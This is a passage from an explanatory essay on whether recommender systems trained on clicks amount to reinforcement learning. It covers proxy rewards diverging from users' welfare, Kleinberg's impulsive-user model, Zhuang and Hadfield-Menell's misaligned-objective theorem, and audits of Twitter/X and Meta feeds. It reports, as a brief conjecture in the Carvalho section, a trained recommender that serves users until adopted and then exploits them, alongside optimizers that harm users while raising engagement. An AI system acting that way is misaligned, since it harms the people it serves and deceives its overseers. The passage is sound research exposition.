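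The multiplying rule applies when a model predicts which item the user will click, as retrieval models often do. But ranking models usually estimate the probability of a click given that the user sees a particular item. That probability is $r(s,a)$ itself, so the old policy's frequencies do not multiply the estimate. With enough rows for each of the ten items, such a model would learn all ten rewards and put item 10 on top after a single retraining, even though it always shows the item it scores highest.

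A new video has too few rows for a reliable estimate of its click rate. If its true click rate is 10 per cent, it has about a 35 per cent chance of getting no clicks in its first ten showings. A system that treated zero as the true rate would never show the video again.

### Engineers as the outer loop

The retraining described so far is automatic. At most companies, engineers also change the model, the training data and the weights. Lambert had these engineers in mind when he wrote in Interconnects that technology companies "are already playing this game", though without a reinforcement learning agent.

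The team's work is a separate loop. An engineer proposes a change, such as a new input or a higher weight on shares. The company then runs an A/B test, randomly assigning some users to the existing system, A, and others to the changed system, B. After days or weeks, it compares the two groups on a metric such as minutes watched, keeps B if B did better, and starts again from there.

In reinforcement learning terms, each action in this outer loop is a whole policy, and the reward is the metric. The loop works by trial and error and keeps the policies that score well. It avoids the main difficulty of learning from logs because each candidate is scored on users who actually receive its recommendations. Chen and colleagues list black-box optimization alongside Q-learning and policy gradients as a family of methods for solving reinforcement learning problems. These black-box methods try out complete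 policies and use only their total scores to choose what to try next. An A/B testing programme is a very slow version of this, with people making the choices.

The metric a company uses to choose between models can also cover a longer period than the models' training does. If the company keeps whichever version had the most listening in week eight, as measured in Spotify's podcast experiment, its choice depends on later effects even if each model is myopic. Those effects may include changes in what users want.

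The outer loop lacks detailed feedback. Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, points out that an A/B test discards users' individual histories and keeps only an aggregate result for each policy. The result does not show which recommendations helped, and engineers have to think of the next policy themselves, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm computes it from its results. Engineers can also test only a handful of candidates at a time, and each test assumes that the users in one group do not affect those in the other, which fails when friends talk or one person has two accounts.

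### The case that practice does not optimize reward

Rohde uses these gaps to argue against the whole picture. He says that applied teams can measure performance rigorously but have no comparably rigorous way to improve it. They build a candidate by optimizing a proxy, often a measure of similarity between users and items taken from a different dataset, such as how often two products appear in the same people's histories. Whether B beats A then depends on whether its proxy happens to track performance better than A's did. The team has no principled way to know this beforehand, which is why Rohde calls the process "shooting in the dark".

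Rohde's argument also covers click models. He concedes that they look like reward optimization, but says the log has far too little data to estimate how every kind of user responds to every item. He imagines 1,000 user interests and 1,000 items, where the best item for each interest has a click rate of 0.9 per cent and all the others have 0.1 per cent. He estimates that telling these rates apart reliably takes 100,000 observations of each pair of interest and item. He puts the total at 100 million records, but his own figures multiply to 100 billion. Real catalogues have far more than 1,000 items, so engineers simplify the problem with hand-chosen features and shortlists of candidates. Rohde argues that the resulting system no longer optimizes reward directly.

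He is even more critical of explicit reinforcement learning. He considers running it on live traffic a variant of A/B testing, and he finds learning sequential strategies from logs with crude estimators "ludicrously ambitious". He would prefer models that learn from the reward directly and use prior information about similar users and items where there is too little data. He is arguing for a particular replacement, so it's reasonable to read his account of current practice with that in mind.

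*The Case for RL-Aligned Ranking in RecSys*, a post in the practitioner newsletter RecsysML + LLMs, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It observes that training makes a ranking model's predictions accurate but does not change the hand-set weights that combine them into a score. Because there is no policy-gradient step, the post says, the system does not optimize value, even though it runs in a live feedback loop.

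This second objection is weaker than it looks. For a myopic learner, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of actions, as in X's published scoring formula, then the weighted sum of predicted probabilities is an estimate of $Q$, and showing the item with the highest estimate is the standard way to turn it into a policy. Reinforcement learning does not require a policy gradient. The post is right about efficiency, because a model trained to make all its predictions accurate may be most accurate where accuracy matters least. That is a reason to expect the system to optimize poorly, but it can still be optimizing something.

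Rohde's objection is stronger, but it applies to only some versions of the claim. It is a strong objection to the idea that a company's recommender steadily maximizes the metric its A/B tests measure, because a team that trains on item similarity and tests on sales has no guarantee that its next model will increase sales. It does not apply to the retraining rule itself, which concerns the logged reward in the training objective, however that reward relates to sales. A model trained on sampled, fresh, click-weighted logs will tend to collect more clicks each round, even if nobody intends this or writes down a Markov decision process.

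It is therefore defensible to say that the video company is doing reinforcement learning, in the sense that many rounds of retraining change its policy with clicks as the reward. The company does not qualify in the stricter sense that Lin and colleagues use, which excludes bandits, because its training gives no credit for anything after the click. It also does not qualify if it fits next-click models and always shows the top result, because the log then has almost no variety for the reward to act on, and each night's training copies the previous day's choices.

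## Why is the user's own reward missing from training?

The retraining rule doesn't require the reward to be a click. If the video company's log had a column for the viewer's own reward, the company could train on that column instead. Each night's retraining would then favour the videos that served her best.

The log has no column for the user's own reward, for three reasons that people often treat as one. An app cannot observe that reward. It can ask the user about it, but answers come too late or too rarely to train on. The company may also have a different goal, such as advertising revenue. Removing one of these obstacles leaves the others in place.

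### Three causes

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the observation problem. It models a viewer's watch time as the quality of the video multiplied by her attention span. The system observes only the watch time, not the attention span, which fades unless good videos replenish it. A drop in watch time could mean that the video was worse than usual, or that a string of poor ones had reduced her attention span. Attention span is also a simpler quantity than whether the evening was worth it to her.

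Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this problem would remain even if a platform's only goal were its users' happiness. The platform would have little or no data on happiness, so it would have to infer it from behaviour. They imagine a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed purely for the user's benefit. The plug-in earns nothing from advertising, but without further information it can still only promote whatever the user engages with most.

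Many platforms survey their users, but Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than observed behaviour. If one showing in 10,000 led to a survey answer, a video shown 50,000 times would have about five answers, too few to judge it for viewers in general, let alone for one viewer. Timing makes this worse, because a viewer who decides on Sunday that she wasted the week's evenings is judging a hundred videos at once, without identifying the ones to blame. Spotify avoided this problem when it waited 60 days for its return-day count, because each return belonged to a particular podcast.

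A perfect measure of user satisfaction would solve both of these problems, but operators might still keep the same training objective. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that computers decide what to show people "primarily so that the companies retain us as reliable customers", and he advised readers to assume the motive is profit rather than malice. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2021) writes that operators have an interest in keeping people engaged whether or not that serves those people in the long run, so he gives the recommender, the user and society separate utility functions.

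### Where the value judgement enters

X's ranking formula is a weighted sum of predicted actions, and two invented posts show how much depends on the weights.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 5 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Political argument | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The photo ranks first when likes and replies have equal weight, and the argument ranks first when a reply counts five times as much as a like. They tie when a reply counts as much as three likes.

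A company can use its log to check the model's prediction that 3 per cent of such users will reply, but not to check whether a reply is worth three likes. Somebody has to decide that, even if they think of it as tuning. Baidu's value of 5 for a click with a thumbs up and VK's rule that one like equals ten finished tracks are decisions of the same kind. A company can run A/B tests to find the weights that most increase some metric, but it still has to make a judgement when it chooses the metric.

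Lambert describes how such judgements have changed. Ranking by clicks encouraged clickbait, which people opened and closed at once. This led to metrics based on dwell time, the time a person spends on a page. He adds that Facebook's preferred metric was, for a while, use of the share button. Each change replaced one recorded behaviour with another.

The choice does affect what a system learns. In experiments with clicks and purchases, *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2020) found that a higher reward for purchases shifted the model's recommendations towards purchases, and that too large a gap between the two rewards made its click recommendations worse. So a well-chosen formula, with negative weights for blocks and reports, could come closer to the user's own reward than clicks alone. But choosing the weights well requires knowing something about that reward,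 at least for some people some of the time.

### Three videos and three retrainings

A badly chosen reward does more damage when training applies it repeatedly. In an invented example, three videos have click rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their value to the user per showing is 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so users would rather not have seen the video they click most. The system starts by showing each video a third of the time, then retrains like the sampling system in the ten-item example, with click rates as the rewards.

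| Retrainings | Share of video 1 (%) | Share of video 2 (%) | Share of video 3 (%) | Clicks per showing | User value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 64.3 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 22.2 | 75.0 | 0.27 | −0.24 |

The company's dashboard shows clicks rising by 36 per cent in three rounds. The user ends up worse off than if the app had shown her nothing, but nothing in the log measures this.

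The retraining rule also gives the size of each step. If $c$ is a video's click rate, $v$ is its value to the user and bars denote averages over the current shares, then

$$\bar v_{k+1} - \bar v_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_k(c, v)}{\bar c_k}.$$

In the first round the covariance is −0.05 and the average click rate is 0.2, so user value falls by 0.25. Training on clicks helps the user when the covariance is positive, meaning that the more clickable items on show tend to be better for her, and harms her when it is negative. If the three values were reversed to −0.5, 0.5 and 1, the same three retrainings would raise user value from 0.33 to 0.85. How closely click rates and user value are related on real platforms has to be measured.

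### A user who is of two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues offer a reason why engagement might not match value. They model the user as two decision-makers: an impulsive "system 1" that reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate "system 2" that looks ahead. They measure the user's welfare by system 2's view.

She consumes items one after another. Each has an average value of $\bar v$ to system 2 until she has had enough, and after each item there is a probability $q$, the content's span, that she still wants more. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. Meanwhile, each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to system 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper calls $p$ the content's moreishness, as with potato chips. Her expected utility $S$ from a visit and her expected session length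 $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \max\left(\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\; 0\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that she wants, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. The second covers the items she consumes after she has had enough, when she gains nothing and still loses $W$ on each item. System 2 foresees both parts, so she doesn't open the app if her total utility would be negative. In that case, her utility and session length are both zero.

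Suppose $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and let the platform vary only the moreishness.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| higher | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tracks session length sees it rise steadily to 15 items, and then the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where the user's utility reaches zero. Utility is measured relative to her other options, so at that point the app is worth no more to her than whatever she gave up for it.

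Session length alone isn't enough to tell which kind of change the platform has made. The nine-item session in the table gives her a utility of 6, but content with no moreishness and a span of 8/9 also produces nine-item sessions and gives her a utility of 18.

Often the platform cannot change one property of its content without changing others. If more moreish content is also more valuable, for example with $\bar v = 3 + p$, then engagement and utility rise together at first. Utility peaks at about 11.5, when sessions are about six items long. Engagement keeps rising to almost 20 items, by which point utility has fallen back to zero.

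Two of the paper's theorems say when to worry. Whenever the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, it is either more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second possibility needs no impulsiveness at all. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Conversely, suppose that no available content has a moreishness above $\alpha$, and that all of it has a value within $\beta$ of some common level $v_0$. Maximizing engagement then costs the user at most

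$$2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[T_S] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T_S$ is the session length under the content that is best for her. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, $v_0 = 3$ and sessions of five items, this is about 1.3, out of a best possible utility of around 10. Under those conditions, engagement is a good guide.

The model is highly simplified, with items drawn independently from an unchanging supply, a user who correctly predicts what a visit will be worth to her, and tastes that past use does not change. It is also only a theory, so it does not show how moreish any actual feed is.

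### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive a similar result without relying on psychology. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that a designer cares about. The designer's utility is continuous and rises with each attribute, but a constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. An optimizer maximizes a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

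One of their examples is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use revenue and engagement quality as the proxy.

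As an example of what this constraint can lead to, separate from the paper's simulation, suppose the two proxy attributes start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimization does what the designers hoped. Past the midpoint, they lose more than they gain from each further increase in the proxy, and the last increase, of 0.14, comes with a loss of almost 2.

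By the paper's first theorem, if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Diversity falls because the attention it uses could raise revenue instead. The second theorem gives conditions under which the designers' utility must eventually fall below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The arithmetic above doesn't meet this second condition, because diversity and well-being stop at zero, so the designers' loss stops at 1.9. If they had started at a utility of 12, they would have gained.

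In this model, only the designer's utility counts. The theorem therefore applies to the user only if the designer cares about her well-being but leaves it out of the proxy, usually because it is hard to measure. If the designer doesn't care about her, there is no misalignment in the paper's sense, although the designer's interests may well conflict with hers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. The optimizer can hold every omitted attribute fixed while it improves the rest, or the designer can keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most. Engineers do something similar to the second when they adjust ranking weights between retraining rounds. Replacing the proxy works in the model because the designer sees the full state of the world at each step, including well-being, and because the optimizer wastes nothing and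 moves slowly enough for the designer to react. A company that can't observe its users' well-being lacks the information to use this method.

### Do choices reveal preferences?

A sceptic can reply that the log does contain the user's own reward, because she clicked freely and economists commonly infer what people want from what they choose. On this view, a platform that overrode her choices in the name of her deeper wishes would be paternalistic.

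Kleinberg and colleagues agree that longer sessions mean happier users when, in their model, system 1 never acts and the platform improves its content's value and span together, but they reject the inference as a general rule. A host who finds that a party guest has emptied a bowl of chips can't tell from the bowl whether the guest wants more or hopes the host will move it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a 2025 paper that builds on this model, argues that logs of what a user consumes on impulse carry no information about what type of person she is, because she didn't choose it deliberately.

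The sceptic's better point is that treating system 2 as the real person is a moral assumption, which the mathematics neither supports nor undermines. $\mathbb{E}[S]$ leaves out the enjoyment that system 1 gets from an item. Someone who thinks idle pleasure is part of a good evening would find smaller losses in the same table.

The dispute is at least partly testable, because a platform can survey people after their sessions and check whether longer sessions go with higher reported utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, beyond some length, longer sessions go with higher utility if span exceeds moreishness and with lower utility if moreishness exceeds span. Even a small survey could therefore help a platform judge how far to trust its behavioural data.

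### Would it be enough to keep people coming back?

A company that maximizes retention has to keep users from leaving, but it can do that while making them worse off. In the table of session lengths above, the user keeps coming back at every level of moreishness up to 0.909, while her utility falls from 10 to 0. Her return shows that the app is worth at least as much to her as the alternative, but not how much more.

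Retention still does better than session length when users have different values of $W$. Raising the moreishness then drives away the busiest users first, so the platform can see its audience shrinking long before everyone quits. A platform that maximized only the number of visitors would choose zero moreishness in that example. Most of this protection disappears if the platform maximizes total time, because longer sessions can make up for lost visitors. The argument also assumes that people return because the visit is worth it. They may return out of habit, which the model leaves out, or because their friends are there.

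Carvalho built a small simulated society to compare recommenders trained on different rewards. Its members play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network, where each player does better by defecting but two cooperators do better than two defectors. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing well. They may also try to replace a defecting neighbour, and the recommender proposes a new one. One recommender earns reward for every replacement, which stands for engagement. An "aligned" recommender earns reward for the number of cooperators at the end.

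The engagement maximizers usually left few cooperators. People only look for new neighbours when their present ones defect, so a recommender that filled the network with cooperators would get no more engagement. The exception was a society of 30, where the best engagement maximizer left about half of the members cooperating. Engagement maximizers therefore don't always do harm, even in a model this simple. The outcome measured is also the share of cooperators in the society, not each user's own reward.

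In these first simulations, nobody could stop using the recommender. Carvalho then let people copy a neighbour's choice of recommender. An engagement maximizer that began with 10 per cent of users failed to spread among people who were finding neighbours locally, while an aligned recommender grew from 10 per cent to slightly more than half. This supports the idea that users abandon systems that serve them badly. The test is weak, though, because Carvalho could not train recommenders for a society that large and used simple rules instead, with the "engagement maximizer" proposing neighbours at random. He also suspects that a trained one might serve users well until they had adopted it and then exploit them.

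### Can learning from logs tolerate a wrong reward?

A surprising experiment suggests that the wrong reward might matter less than all this implies. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took standard datasets for batch reinforcement learning and replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. One task was to make a simulated hopping robot move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that collected the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

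Algorithms that learn from a fixed log are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to situations the log doesn't cover, so they learn to stay within the data. The data also often have a helpful bias. Recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are the ones in which it stayed up. An agent that learns only to stay within the data therefore also learns not to fall, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner does well if either the reward is right or the data have this kind of bias.

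Other papers report similar limits. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, also found that zero or constant rewards often work as well as the true ones on common benchmarks, but that rewards matter when the data are highly varied or come from several tasks. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) shows that one popular algorithm copies the logged behaviour when every reward is zero. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), batch algorithms largely ignore the reward when the log contains only expert behaviour. In Li and colleagues' experiments, wrong rewards hurt performance when several policies had collected the data, or when every recording had the same length.

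A feed's log looks much more like the cases where tolerance fails. It mixes many users, several recommenders and successive versions of the model, and recording didn't stop when a video was bad for someone. All three videos in the example are in the log from the start, so pessimism, which keeps the learner within the data, excludes none of them. A learner that fully maximized clicks would show the third video every time after a single round.

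The bias in a feed's log could even favour the wrong behaviour. Each recording in the log ends when someone leaves the app. If a pessimistic learner treats the end of a session as it treats a fall, it may learn to prolong sessions whatever reward the engineers choose. This is a conjecture, but Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias may conflict with what the user intends, and that training on the right reward would not then produce the right behaviour.

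The experiments used fixed datasets, so they do not show whether tolerance of wrong rewards would last over many rounds of retraining. The mechanism suggests that this depends on the kind of error. If every reward is zero, a learner that copies the log gets no information from the rewards, however often the company retrains. Random rewards favour no item on average, although chance can still change how often each item is recommended. Clicks, however, favour the same items every time. Pessimism keeps each new policy close to the latest log, but the previous policy produced that log, so small steps in one direction add up.

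Tolerance of a wrong reward might last if the log never contained anything harmful, as in a carefully curated catalogue. But new uploads keep widening the range of items in the log, and platforms widen it deliberately when they explore. Li and colleagues found that wider data improve the best policy a learner can reach with the true reward, but can also make the learner more sensitive to a wrong one. A platform that explores to learn more about its videos therefore depends more on having chosen the right reward.

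## How far does engagement differ from what users say they want?

Retraining on clicks helps users only if the videos they click most also tend to be better for them. To check this, researchers need to know both what people did with some content and what they thought of it. Preferences inferred from behaviour are called revealed preferences, and those reported in surveys are called stated preferences. A stated preference can also differ from the user's own reward, because she may answer carelessly or misjudge what is good for her, but it is evidence about that reward that doesn't come from clicks.

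### Twitter's feed against a chronological one

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X) tweet by tweet. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a paid online panel. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts.

Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the top ten tweets from their personalized feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets beforehand. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten tweets that would have topped the participant's chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They could take part up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 usable surveys.

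For each tweet, the survey asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter.

| Tweets | Feed | Yes (%) | Indifferent (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Chronological | 62.6 | 24.0 | 13.4 |
| All | Engagement | 64.8 | 21.9 | 13.3 |
| Political | Chronological | 59.8 | 24.0 | 16.2 |
| Political | Engagement | 55.7 | 22.4 | 22.0 |

Across all tweets, the engagement feed scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on how much users said they wanted the tweets, or about two more wanted tweets in every hundred. On political tweets it scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Milli and colleagues note that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed in Twitter's own A/B tests. Twitter's ranking therefore increased usage while hardly changing how much of the feed people said they wanted.

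The same table shows that people wanted nearly two thirds of what the algorithm chose, even though 43 per cent of its tweets came from accounts they didn't follow, against 31 per cent in the chronological feed. If ranking by engagement generally went against what people say they want, the algorithm should have done much worse than a feed built around the accounts they chose to follow.

The clearest differences were emotional. Participants judged tweet authors in the engagement feed to be angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. In that feed, 62 per cent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Reading the engagement feed made people angrier themselves (0.27 standard deviations) but also slightly happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to select algorithms that keep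 users coming back. They were right only about happiness, so A/B testing had not filtered out content that made people angry.

The audit did not record whether participants later liked or replied to each tweet. It tests a ranking rule based on predicted engagement and doesn't measure how closely each person's clicks match their own answers.

### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets with the best survey answers among the roughly twenty each participant had rated, breaking ties at random. A fourth version subtracted half a point from any tweet that expressed hostility towards its author's political opponents. Since "yes" counted as 1 and "indifferent" as 0, a hostile tweet that the participant wanted still ranked above one she was indifferent to.

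| Average per tweet | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader wants it (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Hostile to political opponents (%) | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 5.4 |

The rise to 0.89 in the first row is partly automatic, because the researchers ranked the tweets by the same answers they then averaged. A live platform would have to predict those answers, so it would do worse. The other rows are more informative because the researchers did not rank the tweets by anger or happiness. Choosing the tweets people said they wanted still removed much of the extra anger and made readers happier.

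The stated-preference feed was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed, and there were fewer tweets from political opponents overall. A drawback is that users who got exactly what they asked for might see less disagreement. The half-point penalty removed hostility towards both sides and avoided the tilt towards the reader's own side, without lowering stated preference. These results come from a pool of twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

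### Likes, reposts and replies

Some kinds of engagement may reflect what people want better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, using a sample of 715 American X users. They recruited the users in September and October 2024 to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model scored each post for the values it expressed. The researchers estimated which values made the algorithm more likely to promote a post from an account the user followed. They compared the resulting ranking of values with the user's own, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

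Posts from the accounts participants followed matched the participants' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's choices among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with those values. The researchers also looked at what participants did in the next 24 hours.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
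| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts agree with stated values, but replies don't, perhaps because people often reply to argue. A feed trained only on likes and reposts might therefore look quite different. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

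Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which users reply to posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, but they say this still needs a causal test. The evidence about replies is also limited, because the analysis of personal engagement uses only 961 events from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, there were only about 65. A replication again found a negative correlation between promoted posts and Democrats' values (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

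Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed the algorithm had once favoured replies but said this was no longer true. In a statement reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, which cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but he named the reply predictor as the largest cause of ragebait, which fits the study's explanation.

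General values are also an indirect measure of what someone wants from a feed. A person who puts caring first may still open X to follow court rulings, so a correlation of −0.15 doesn't mean they would reject most of the posts. In two other studies, people shaped the feed itself. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which users set weights on the values they wanted to see. The resulting feeds matched their personal values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared a news feed that maximized engagement with feeds that young adults had curated. The curated feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than random feeds did, which suggests that people tended to move its top items down.

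### Survey answers against platform data

Platforms can compare behaviour with survey answers on a much larger scale. On Facebook Reels, a short-video feed, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares the answers with the predictions of the company's earlier rules for inferring interest. Viewers confirmed 48.3 per cent of the matches that the rules predicted. The rules identified 45.4 per cent of the videos that viewers considered a match, and classified 59.5 per cent of videos correctly overall.

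Together, these three figures imply that about 39 per cent of the videos matched the viewer's interests. Labelling every video "no match" would therefore have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Meta's rules. The rules still provided some information, since 48 per cent of the videos they marked as matches were matches, compared with about 34 per cent of the rest. Meta doesn't describe the rules in detail, so this is a test of one company's method and not of engagement in general.

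Meta then trained a small model on the survey answers. Its inputs included the main ranking model's predictions of what viewers would do and new features describing users and videos. The small model was right 71.5 per cent of the time. Behaviour may therefore contain much more information about people's interests than the old rules extracted from it.

In an A/B test with over 10 million users, Meta gave the new model's predictions some weight in ranking. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. This is a company's report on its own product, but it is direct evidence that engagement and satisfaction can rise together. Because engagement rose, the old ranking had not reached the highest engagement possible, so the test can't show what would happen if more of one meant less of the other.

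On Instagram Reels, viewers liked videos that matched their declared interests more often than other videos, but spent less time on them. *CLEAR* (2026) compared the two kinds of recommendation among viewers who had declared at least one interest. These viewers liked 11.55 per cent of the matching videos and 9.90 per cent of the others. When they used the feed's content controls, their positive taps outnumbered negative ones by 6.4 to 1 on matching videos and by about 3 to 1 on others. They spent 10 per cent less time on each matching video and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip it within three seconds.

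Ranking by likes would favour the matching videos, while ranking by watch time would demote them. The comparison is only descriptive, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as length. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that watch time depends on a video's duration and doesn't always reflect interest. It can also include the seconds before a viewer realizes she isn't interested.

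Survey answers sometimes predict behaviour better than other behaviour does. In *Retentive Relevance*, a study from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked viewers in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers were better than engagement signals at predicting whether people came back the next day, especially for users with little history. A company that wants retention can therefore benefit from asking users, even if it has no interest in their welfare.

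### Enjoyment and regret

People can enjoy something and still think afterwards that it was a poor use of their time. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off after the "ideal" ones and thought their time had been better spent. They were also more willing to pay for the "ideal" service and to use it again.

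These results suggest that whether clicks reflect satisfaction depends on the survey question. Clicks would have matched users' answers to "Did you enjoy this?" but not to "Was this time well spent?" The results also fit Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a deliberate self, although users here enjoyed their impulsive choices.

*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used 34,000 smartphone screenshots to study regret. The length of a session, people's reasons for opening the app, and the time they spent on recommended posts, subscribed posts and comments all helped predict whether they regretted the session. After accounting for these factors, the researchers found no significant difference between apps. The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is weak evidence that the apps were equally regrettable. Intention is harder for a platform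 to use, because its logs record that people opened the app but not why.

### What a survey answer can and cannot show

Users must rely on memory when they are asked about last week's viewing. Researchers can largely avoid this problem when they ask about single items. Milli and colleagues showed each tweet beside the questions, and Bakhshi and colleagues asked immediately after the video, with a playable thumbnail on the screen.

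People who don't answer surveys are harder to account for. Bakhshi and colleagues gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups until respondents and non-respondents looked alike in age, region, activity and time on the platform. This can correct only for differences the company has recorded. Viewers who skip surveys because they are fed up with the app may look the same in the data as viewers who skip them because they are enjoying the next video. In-app surveys also miss everyone who has already quit. Milli and colleagues' participants had to be willing to install software and rate about twenty tweets for ten dollars. They were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey, with 53 per cent under 35 compared with 33 per cent, and more of them were Democrats.

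People may also give answers that make them look good, such as saying they want serious news when they would rather watch a fight. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't explain all the answers in their survey, since participants readily said they wanted tweets attacking the other political side, even though that isn't a very respectable answer.

Even sincere answers can be hard to turn into a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview helped people express preferences that they had not written down themselves. They approved the resulting descriptions but did not prefer feeds based on them to the baseline feed. In the interviews, people had expressed many separate wishes without establishing which mattered most. The researchers later added a step in which users rank their priorities.

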